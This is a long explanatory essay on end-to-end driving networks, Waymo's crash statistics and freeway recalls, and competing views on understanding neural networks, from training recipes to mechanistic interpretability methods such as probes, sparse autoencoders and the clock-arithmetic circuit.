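In *Software 2.0*, an essay from November 2017, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a new kind of programming. Instead of writing every instruction, a person states a goal for the program's behaviour and picks an architecture, which defines a range of possible programs. Gradient descent then searches that range for one that works. The data set takes the place of the source code. When the network fails in a rare case, the programmers add labelled examples of it and train again. Karpathy expects people to program this way wherever they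 can check results repeatedly with little effort and the algorithm is hard to write.

Karpathy admits that the resulting networks work well but that "it's very hard to tell how". In many applications, people will have to choose between a model they understand that is 90% accurate and one they don't understand that is 99% accurate. The second makes a tenth as many mistakes, but its accuracy has to be measured by a test, and the toy car that brakes by the dashboard light scores 100% on every recording. Accuracy can therefore settle the choice only if the models are tested in conditions similar to those they will be used in.

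### What engineers find hard to write down

Tesla used to build its driving system from separate modules, which were easier to debug. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Ashok Elluswamy, 2025) gives the company's reasons for moving to a single network. One is that people's preferences about driving are hard to put into code. For example, a car approaching an obstacle loses time if it brakes too early and has to brake uncomfortably hard if it waits too long, and the right moment depends on the speed and the situation.

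The puddle is a harder case because an engineer can write one rule against entering the oncoming lane and another against driving through deep puddles, but must then decide how to weigh them against each other. Elluswamy (2026) points out in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that this depends on whether a car is coming, and that an empty-looking lane isn't enough reason to enter it if something blocks the view. In the post that Teslarati quotes, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and says that training on human data gives robots "values that are aligned with what humans value".

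That somewhat overrates human data. Recordings show what drivers did, including speeding and tailgating, and what people do is only a rough guide to what they value. Tesla selects its training examples, so somebody's judgment of good driving still enters the system.

Elluswamy's other main argument is about the interfaces between modules. Suppose a perception module turns the camera images s into a summary p(s), such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and a planner q chooses an action from the summary:

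action = q(p(s))

If two scenes have the same summary, the car does the same thing in both, however good the planner is. Elluswamy shows one video in which a Tesla waits until every chicken has crossed the road, and another in which a car backs up and goes around geese that are standing still. A list of birds and their positions could easily omit this difference. Engineers could add a "chicken leg detector", as Elluswamy jokes in the 2026 talk, but the next unusual scene would need a different detector. In a network trained as a whole, the gradients of the loss reach the weights nearest the camera, so training determines what information later layers receive.

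But a narrow interface can also help by discarding information. A perception module that reported only the vehicles ahead would leave out the dashboard light, which would rule out the bad solutions that rely on it. By Tesla's count, 30 seconds of driving produce about two billion input tokens (small pieces of video and other data), which the network has to reduce to two numbers, the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy is well aware that the network can pick up "all kinds of spurious correlations" in the process. Tesla's remedy is to search its fleet for rare and varied events to train on. This works if the data include cases where the real cause and the misleading cue do not occur together, as in the single recording of a broken bulb.

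Elluswamy says "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions". The network can also output a 3D reconstruction of the scene or an explanation in words, but these are extras that Tesla uses for debugging. He calls evaluation the hardest of Tesla's problems. A random sample from the fleet is mostly uneventful highway driving, so Tesla assembles test sets of unusual situations. It also replays old failures in its simulator with a new network in control. In one of these, the old network drove too close to a pedestrian, and the new one moves over much earlier.

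### How many miles a safety claim needs

On real roads, the outcomes that matter most are rare. Suppose fatal events happen independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

P(no events) = e^(−λn)

If λ is 3/n, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%. A rate higher than 3/n would make a clean record even less likely. So after n miles without an event, 3/n is an upper bound on the rate, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

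In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this bound to self-driving cars. They used an American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A single death raises the bound to about 4.74/n and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

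Testing for common outcomes takes far less driving. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates are involved in about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show a lower rate.

### Waymo's record on surface streets

Waymo (2026) announced its latest safety figures on September 24. By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's safety page gives crash rates and percentage reductions, which imply roughly the following totals. The totals include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

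| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so Waymo weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. It also raises the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77,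 and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment to the figures for airbags and serious injuries, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too.

Chance doesn't explain the gap either. Three serious crashes is a small number, so the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as 8.8, but that would still be 85% below 58.

Some differences remain. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is fair for measuring how Waymo changes the present situation but doesn't show how it compares with a sober, attentive person. Waymo says that no perfect comparison exists. Its staff published the method in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data and redo the calculation. David Zuby of the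 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whom Waymo quotes on the page, praises this openness because it supports independent research, so he is endorsing the disclosure more than the 82%.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, is more cautious. Interviewed by Sataua (2026) for *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, Reimer says that the software and the vehicles keep changing, so a car on the road today may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Reimer adds that remote staff help cars that run into problems, so the record reflects the work of both the cars and the staff.

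Waymo's total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle the question about deaths. The rule of three requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's page groups deaths and serious injuries together. The rate of 1.09 is also an average over all American roads, while Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas with hardly any snow.

The record supports judging a system by its behaviour more than it supports training a single network end to end. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar, detailed maps, several models and the separate checking layer. Tesla's software is closer to what Sutton and Karpathy had in mind. Elluswamy reports that Teslas go at least twice as far between collisions when the self-driving software is on as when a person is driving. But in customers' cars somebody sits at the wheel and can take over, so this comparison is between a person with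 the software and a person without it.

### The freeway closures

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account to the federal road-safety regulator, lists six cases in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

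Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began updating the software on June 16. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more entries between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software again on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

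On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited three cars that had entered a closure near Burlingame, and another that had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. (Sataua dates the Burlingame entries to November 5, so they may not be the three that the recall notice dates to November 9.) Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, and on November 19 it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, and at the end of November its only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

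The public record contains little about the cause. For the spring entries, Waymo told NHTSA that the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a fault in the car's priorities and the second is a fault in its perception. The only component listed in the report is the entire fifth-generation driving system. The November notice describes the behaviour, with cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Neither document attributes the fault to a learned network, a hand-written rule or a map, so the incidents are not evidence against learned driving in particular.

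After the May entries, Waymo looked for root causes, changed the software and went back to the freeways, and the same kind of error returned. This is some evidence about repairing a system by watching what it does. Either Waymo had missed a cause or the repair didn't cover every case. Outsiders can't tell whether a better view of the internals would have helped.

The DMV also judged Waymo by behaviour. It didn't need to understand the software to see that the cars kept driving into places where people were working. The crash rate didn't reveal the problem, because driving into a work area without a collision doesn't raise it.

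### Rare conditions and new versions

An average rate is a weighted sum. If a rare condition makes up a share q of the miles, then

average rate = (1 − q) · r₀ + q · r₁

where r₀ is the crash rate in ordinary driving and r₁ is the rate in the rare condition. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through some such condition, and the car is 100 times as likely to crash there. The average rises by only about 1%. For Waymo, this would mean about two extra injury crashes among 182, a number that varies by 13 or so through chance alone.

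Looking at the rare miles separately doesn't solve the problem. One ten-thousandth of 271.3 million is about 27,000 miles. Even if there were no injury crashes in those miles, the rate could still be as high as about 110 per million by the rule of three, or 29 times the human average. To test a rare condition, a developer has to think of it first and then create it on a test track or in simulation. Waymo's other recalls show how varied these conditions are. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road.

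Reimer's point about changing software also affects the statistics, because the rule of three assumes a constant rate and an update can change it. If a company replaces a version after 10 million miles without a death, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. Injury crashes are much easier to check. Human drivers would have about 38 over that distance, and a version as good as Waymo's average would have about seven, so a serious decline in everyday driving would soon show up.

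Developers can use an older version's miles as evidence about a new version only if they assume that the update left most of the driving unchanged. This assumption about the software is often reasonable, and developers can support it by running both versions through the same simulated drives, but they can't derive it from the mileage. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough using a "safety case", a formal argument that includes an explanation of the system as well as test results. It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check that process.

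### Licensing people and licensing software

States license human drivers after an examiner has watched them drive for a short while, even though nobody can say which neurons in their brains recognise a stop sign. It would be strange to demand more of a self-driving car with a far longer driving record than any person could build up in a lifetime.

California already licenses driverless cars largely on behaviour. Rules it approved in April 2026 require manufacturers to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they can apply to offer a service. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports a minimum of 50,000 miles at each stage for light vehicles. This is a very weak statistical test, because an average human driver would have about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

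A short driving test works for people because the examiner already knows a lot about them. Candidates have much the same eyes and brains as the millions of people who already drive, and they have spent years learning what a barrier or a police officer's raised hand means. Someone who stops properly at a red light will almost certainly not drive between cones towards a road crew, so the examiner doesn't test for that. A network that passes the same test may do the task differently from a person, and may make mistakes that no examiner would think to check for.

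The comparison also fails because a licence covers one driver, whose bad habits affect one car, whereas copies of the same software share their faults. NHTSA's report on the spring entries estimates that all 3,871 recalled systems had the defect. Repairs are shared too, and by June 29 every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. A fleet can make the same mistake seven times in one day, so there is a case for holding it to a higher standard even if its average is already better.

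## The view that the training recipe is what can be understood

The engineers who train a driving network know far more about how it learned than a driving examiner knows about how a candidate learned. They wrote the training code, chose the loss and can look up every recording the network was trained on. Lillicrap and Kording think that, at least for now, this knowledge of the training is the best understanding anyone has of a neural network, and that people who want to understand networks or brains should concentrate on how they learn.

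### The argument from compression

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The code that defines and trains a network is short, and people understand it.
2. Most of what a trained network knows comes from the world, and training stores it in the weights.
3. The world is full of peculiar facts that no short set of rules can replace.
4. People can grasp a description only if it is compact.
5. So people should look for understanding in the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, and not in the trained weights.

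Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. University courses teach what such code does, and a student who understands it can adapt it to a new task. Someone who has only the trained weights can do little with them except recognise the same kinds of object.

Lillicrap and Kording use what adults know about balloons as an example of what ends up in the weights. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and in a famous song they are red. Nobody could work these facts out from general principles. People know roughly 30,000 categories of object, each with its own facts, so a system that matches them must store a lot. Attempts to shrink trained networks give some support to this claim. In 2019, nobody could readily get a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable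 values, and people couldn't understand the smaller networks either.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people can grasp only compact descriptions. Lillicrap and Kording say that this feels true to practitioners, but they acknowledge that someone may find a way to reason about systems that have no compact description. Doctors already understand much about the human body, which probably has no compact description.

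### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, will always win or draw. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. Learning a fact that rules out half of these games hardly helps, because 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹ remain.

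The number of possible games is a poor measure of how hard it is to describe good play. Suppose two players start with two piles of 1,000 stones each. They take turns removing any number of stones from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. There are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible games, but the second player can always win by following one rule, which is to copy each of the first player's moves in the other pile.

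The better evidence about Go is that people have long tried to distil it into instructional books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording describe its rules as heavy-tailed, meaning that a player who has learned any small number of them still has a lot to gain from the rest. A player who follows a short, accurate summary of Go can therefore still play badly. Driving probably has a heavy tail too. Keeping to the lane at a steady speed works in most nuScenes scenes, but not in those with geese, puddles or a row of cones.

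### The programme in neuroscience

Lillicrap and Kording meant this mainly as advice to neuroscientists. They estimated that human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits of information. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, put the number of adjustable connections in the brain at more than 100 trillion. That leaves less than one bit for every 16,000 connections, so DNA can't encode the strength of each one. It can encode a recipe for growing and adjusting the connections, and that recipe might be short enough to understand.

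Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, suggested that the brain minimises cost functions (another name for losses), and that these differ between brain regions and change as a person grows up. In 2019 Richards and colleagues proposed that researchers studying any neural system, artificial or biological, look for its objective functions, learning rules and architecture. On this view, these three determine what individual neurons do, so scientists don't need a separate account of each neuron.

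The programme is harder to carry out on brains than on machines. The makers of a driving network already have its training recipe, but neuroscientists have to infer the brain's from behaviour, anatomy and recorded activity. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which models with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses about equally well. So a good match to those responses doesn't show which recipe produced them, just as a low loss doesn't show how a network solves its task.

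### Direct fit

Hasson and colleagues explain how a simple training recipe could produce a network with no simple description. In what they call direct fit, training adjusts a huge number of weights to fit a huge number of examples until the network can interpolate between them. The network doesn't need to find the rule that generated the examples.

Hasson and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of about 180,600 weights, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave with x between −5 and 5. Within that range, the network predicted new points as well as the sine formula, which has one adjustable number. For x between −15 and −5 or between 5 and 15, the formula still worked but the network failed. They then replaced the outer parts of the wave with an arbitrary wandering line and trained the network on 30,000 points from the whole range. The network now fitted the whole range, while the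 sine formula was useless outside the middle. They argue that if the real world is more like the wandering line, broad and dense data will help a network more than a simple rule.

Hasson and colleagues apply this to perception and parts of language, but leave open how people discover general laws. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports simulations that support direct fit as a way of learning to see.

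Hasson and colleagues call networks "glass boxes" because engineers choose the architecture, data and learning rule and can inspect every weight. People call them black boxes only because they expect to find human-readable rules inside. Hasson and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman's statement makes creation necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since people baked bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

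People who hold this view also warn that a rule found in a trained network is probably a property of the data more than of the network. The warning is fair for the sine wave but too strong as a general claim. The toy car's recordings can't explain why one model relies mostly on the light and another mostly on the car ahead, because that difference is in the models' weights.

Hasson and colleagues' favourite comparison is with evolution. The theory of natural selection is simple but can't predict which species will exist in a million years, and they ask whether biologists should therefore admit that they don't understand evolution. Biologists surely shouldn't, but they also study how the heart works, which a surgeon needs to know.

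### What the recipe predicts

If knowing the recipe amounts to understanding the network, it should help people predict how the network will fail, and it often does, without anyone having to look inside the network. NVIDIA's engineers knew that a network trained only on good driving would not learn to recover from mistakes, so they changed the data. Someone who hears that a self-driving car was trained among copies of itself can guess that it will drive as if others will give way. Hasson and colleagues point out that a face-recognition network trained only on Western faces will do worse on East Asian ones.

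The recipe can even predict something about a network's internals. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add in clock arithmetic with 31 hours. Every learning rule that got the networks to work on unseen sums led to the same Fourier method, but the rule determined how many units the networks used. With a standard rule, they effectively used about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. This rose to about 254 when the team gave every unit an equally strong learning signal, and the random starting weights made little difference. Networks that used more units worked better after the team deleted units at random, while those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast. These results are a success for the recipe view, although Sager and colleagues could check that the method was the same only because earlier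 researchers had worked it out from trained networks.

Predicting which cue a particular car will steer by is much harder. The same code can produce different solutions from different starting weights, as happened with the XOR networks that Theiss and colleagues trained. A person can work out on paper where the toy car's two weights will settle, but the practical way to find out for a full-sized network is to train it, which produces a list of numbers that nobody can understand by reading them.

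The recipe is also short only because it leaves out the data. Hasson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network twice with the same architecture, loss, learning rule and images, once with the correct labels and once with shuffled ones. Both trained networks matched nearly 100% of their training labels, but only the one trained on correct labels could classify new images. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, asks whether scientists are "doomed to carry around the full ImageNet dataset" as part of their account of vision.

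Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and divide their account into principles that people can communicate and data that they can't. This division is awkward for safety, because the fault in the toy car comes from the data (the recordings), and studying the architecture, loss and learning rule would not reveal it.

People also understand the training code better than why it works. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) aims to fill this gap with a mathematical theory of training, which it calls "learning mechanics". It describes mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" but presents the two fields as complementary. Interpretability researchers would supply findings for the theory to explain, and the theory would make their basic assumptions precise and explain how mechanisms form during training.

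### Short accounts of parts

Even if Lillicrap and Kording are right that no compact description could do the whole of a network's task, there may still be short accounts of how the network is organised, of one of its parts, or of what caused one decision. A telephone directory is very hard to compress, because nobody can work out one person's number from another's, but one sentence explains how to use it and one entry explains why a caller reached a particular house. Similarly, nobody can write a short set of rules for playing Go well, but a commentator can often explain in a sentence why one move lost a group of stones. An engineer who wants to know why a car braked on a particular occasion needs only an account of what caused that decision.

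Lillicrap and Kording partly allow for this. They say a simplified model of how the brain controls eye movements might help to predict those movements, but deny that such a model could do a complicated task by itself. They are less hopeful about a comparison with physics, where temperature and pressure sum up a gas without any description of its atoms. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

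This is a good reason not to expect a summary like temperature, but neither it nor the telephone directory example shows whether a network's parts are intelligible. The cause of one decision could be spread over thousands of units, each contributing a little. Only work on actual networks can show how often that happens.

Some neuroscientists were doing such work before Lillicrap and Kording wrote. Training does not fully determine how a network does a task. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, treat this as a reason to study the trained network's internal workings, because the mechanism it learns is a new hypothesis about how a brain might do the same task.

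Lindsay thinks more compact descriptions of whole networks may also exist, and cites a study in which researchers could guess as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. Compressing a network this way doesn't necessarily make it understandable. Five per cent of the 250,000 weights in NVIDIA's network would still be 12,500 numbers.

The interpretability paper *Zoom In* proposes treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth thousands of hours of study, rather than searching for one simple explanation of a whole network. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of such effort have given no insight into how AI systems behave, because the field rests on a flawed assumption.

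### Writing a network by hand

The intermediate language that Lillicrap and Kording imagine also provides a test for any proposed description of how a network works. A programmer should be able to build the network by hand from the description. This test is demanding but useful, because an explanation can sound convincing and still be too vague to turn into weights.

Researchers have understood at least one part of a network well enough to build a version of it by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they worked out how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves, then used the same ideas to build a set of curve detectors from scratch. The handmade detectors respond much like the learned ones to curves of many sizes and orientations. But recognising a curve takes far less knowledge of the world than recognising a balloon.

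Lillicrap and Kording concede that an intermediate language for whole networks may still be found, since people have often done things that once seemed impossible. They suggest analysing trained networks much as Kording and a colleague had earlier tried to analyse a microprocessor. They also accept that it may be impossible to understand a network trained on a complex task, and would like to see a proof if so. Another possibility they raise is that future AI systems might understand networks that people can't.

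AI systems can already write some networks. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) asked GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, to build, change and analyse small networks without training anything. It succeeded in all 85 cases where it had to build a network and the specification determined the correct weights. One such task was to turn a short program into a network that would follow it for 100,000 steps. The model succeeded in 19 of 41 cases where the network had to handle real data that the model had not seen, such as photographs. Some specifications fixed part of the network in advance, so these 19 should not be counted as image recognisers written from scratch.

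The split is close to the one Lillicrap and Kording would predict, between tasks with a known rule and tasks that depend on facts about the world. But a newer version of the model did much better on a set of 30 hard cases, so the limit is moving. And in five of the groups of tasks where GPT-6-Astra failed, programs of 2 to 30 lines solve most cases, so not all the failures were due to a world too complicated to summarise.

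## The view that a trained network's solution can be read from its weights

GPT-6-Astra wrote small networks without training them, working out the weights from a description of the task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead start from trained weights and try to recover a description of what those weights compute. Chris Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind are two of the best-known advocates of this work.

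### The case for reverse engineering

Their argument begins with how much access researchers have to a network. A researcher who has the weights can read every activation, change any of them and run the same input again, whereas a neuroscientist can record only some of the cells in a brain and can never run the same moment twice. Sharkey and colleagues, who include Nanda and several of Olah's colleagues, point out that researchers have no such access to any biological mind.

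Trained networks often get new inputs right, so they must be doing something more general than looking up memorised answers. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning is that this ability comes from shared computation, meaning that the network uses the same internal steps for many different inputs. If so, a correct description of one step would hold for every input that involves it, including untested ones. Access to the weights would be of little use if they held only a vast table of memorised cases.

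People can't safely guess these steps from a network's good behaviour either. Sharkey and colleagues mention image networks that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The fingers are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right, like the light on the toy car's dashboard.

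Lillicrap and Kording would reply that the training recipe is simple but the result is too complicated to grasp. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, including Olah, accept much of this but draw the opposite conclusion. Like Hasson and colleagues, they compare training with evolution, but stress that biologists made progress by building microscopes and describing what they saw. On this view, interpretability is at the stage of building microscopes, and nobody should expect a short theory of the whole network yet.

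Most of the methods below do only part of the job of finding a network's parts, proposing roles for them and testing the proposals.

### Heat maps of the steering network

A heat map marks the regions of an input that seem to matter most to the output. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, made heat maps for NVIDIA's steering network, by then named PilotNet. Five of its layers slide small filters over the image, and each filter produces a map of activations. The method works backwards through these layers:

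1. In each layer, average the maps from all the filters into one.
2. Enlarge the map from the deepest layer to the size of the map from the layer before, and multiply the two point by point.
3. Repeat with each earlier layer until the map is as large as the camera image, then rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

Because of the multiplication, a spot is bright only if every layer was active there. In the team's examples, the bright spots include lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. Parked cars lit up on a road with no painted lanes, and the grass at the edge lit up on another road. The map also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, of a kind the team thought had never appeared in the training data.

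However, the map shows only where the network was active, and an active region may not have affected the steering. The method leaves out the last three layers, which turn image features into a steering command, and ignores the trained weights between the layers it does include. In the toy car, the light and the car ahead are both active whenever the driver brakes, so an activity map would highlight both equally, whichever one the model relies on.

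The NVIDIA team therefore tested the maps. In a sample of 200 images, they shifted the highlighted regions sideways, along with a 30-pixel margin, and left the rest of the picture in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the network steers by something in the highlighted regions, although the wide margin, which the team chose by trial, made the test easier to pass. The region around a parked car also contains the kerb and the car's shadow, and the test can't determine which of these the network uses.

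### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a network has registered a car ahead, engineers can train a probe, a simple model that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. They label some images by hand, record the activations h of one layer for each image, and fit a formula such as

p(car ahead) = σ(v · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting adjusts only v and b, not the network's own weights. If the probe does well on new images, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019, many of which looked for grammatical categories or sentence length in the activations of language networks.

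A probe can find only what somebody thought to label, and it can't show that the network uses the information. Suppose the toy car has weights (1, 0), so it ignores the light. A probe trained on its inputs would still detect the light perfectly.

An intervention does test for use. The researcher changes an activation by hand, lets the rest of the network run, and watches the output. To remove the direction that a probe has found, for example, one can scale v to length 1 and replace h with

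h − (v · h) v

If the car stops braking for vehicles ahead, the network was using something along that direction. This is causal evidence, but it is only as precise as the change, which may also alter other information carried by that direction or produce activations unlike any the network normally has. If the car still brakes, the network may have the same information elsewhere. Before intervening, a researcher also has to decide which of thousands of activations, or combinations of them, to change.

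### Why single units mix several meanings

Individual units are the obvious parts to change, and in image networks researchers have found many with a clear role. In language models, though, a typical unit responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that the network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

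A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has only two activations but has to represent three concepts, and training has settled on these directions, 120° apart:

- car ahead: (1, 0)
- red light: (−0.5, 0.87)
- pedestrian: (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither activation stands for one concept, but a later unit can still detect a pedestrian by multiplying the two activations by −0.5 and −0.87 and adding the results. If only a pedestrian is present, this gives 1, while the matching sums for the other two concepts give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. The detectors are less accurate when concepts occur together. With a car ahead and a red light, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the detectors for those two concepts each give 0.5 instead of 1. So a network can fit in extra concepts with little loss of accuracy as long as few of them are present at once.

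A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. It rewrites h as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The directions dᵢ, called features, are the same for every input. The amounts aᵢ change with the input and can't be negative. The list is usually much longer than the number of units in the layer. In a common version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

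‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which penalises any difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity rule, which penalises every feature in use, so most amounts end up at zero. λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Both terms are necessary. In the two-activation example, the amounts (1, 1, 0) rebuild (0.5, 0.87) exactly, and they correspond to a car and a red light. But the three directions add up to zero, so (2, 2, 1) rebuilds the same activations just as well, and so do infinitely many other lists. The sparsity term selects (1, 1, 0) because its amounts add up to 2 instead of 5. This is the right answer if concepts are rare and separate, but the reconstruction loss alone can't show whether they are.

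Nothing in this training refers to meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a person or a language model names each feature afterwards, by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. A sparse autoencoder therefore supplies parts and, with further work, proposed roles for them, but testing those roles still requires interventions.

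Features explain a computation once someone works out how they affect each other. If a feature with activation a connects to a later feature with weight w, it contributes a · w to that later feature. A circuit is a small set of such connections that is supposed to carry out one job. In a driving network, features for brake lights and for a shrinking gap might both feed a feature for braking. Researchers can test this by suppressing the brake-light feature, which should weaken the braking feature by roughly a · w and leave features for lane position unchanged.

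### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known complete success is a small network that learned clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network was a transformer, the type behind modern language models, with one layer of attention followed by 512 ordinary units. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and soon got all the training sums right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

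The network treats numbers as angles. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. A full turn ends where it started, so there is no need to subtract 12.

A network doesn't have a clock hand, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. For a number a and an angle w per step, these are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network then combines them by the identities taught in school trigonometry:

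cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 9 and 5 on the ordinary clock, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The first line gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score:

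cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

On the clock, the score for 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is exactly 1 without rounding. No cosine is larger than 1, so 2 has the highest score. The scores for 1 and 3 are 0.87, and the score for 8, on the opposite side, is −1.

With 113 hours, the best candidates on a single clock would score almost the same. The network gets around this by using five clocks that run at different speeds. On each one, w is k/113 of a full turn, and in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, the five values of k are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They call these the key frequencies. The network adds the scores from all five. For 100 + 50, where the right answer is 37, the scores come out as follows if all five count equally:

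| Candidate answer | Score with k = 14 alone | Score with all five |
|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

The 14-speed clock barely separates 37 from 45, and the 42-speed clock does little better, but the total for all five clocks separates them clearly.

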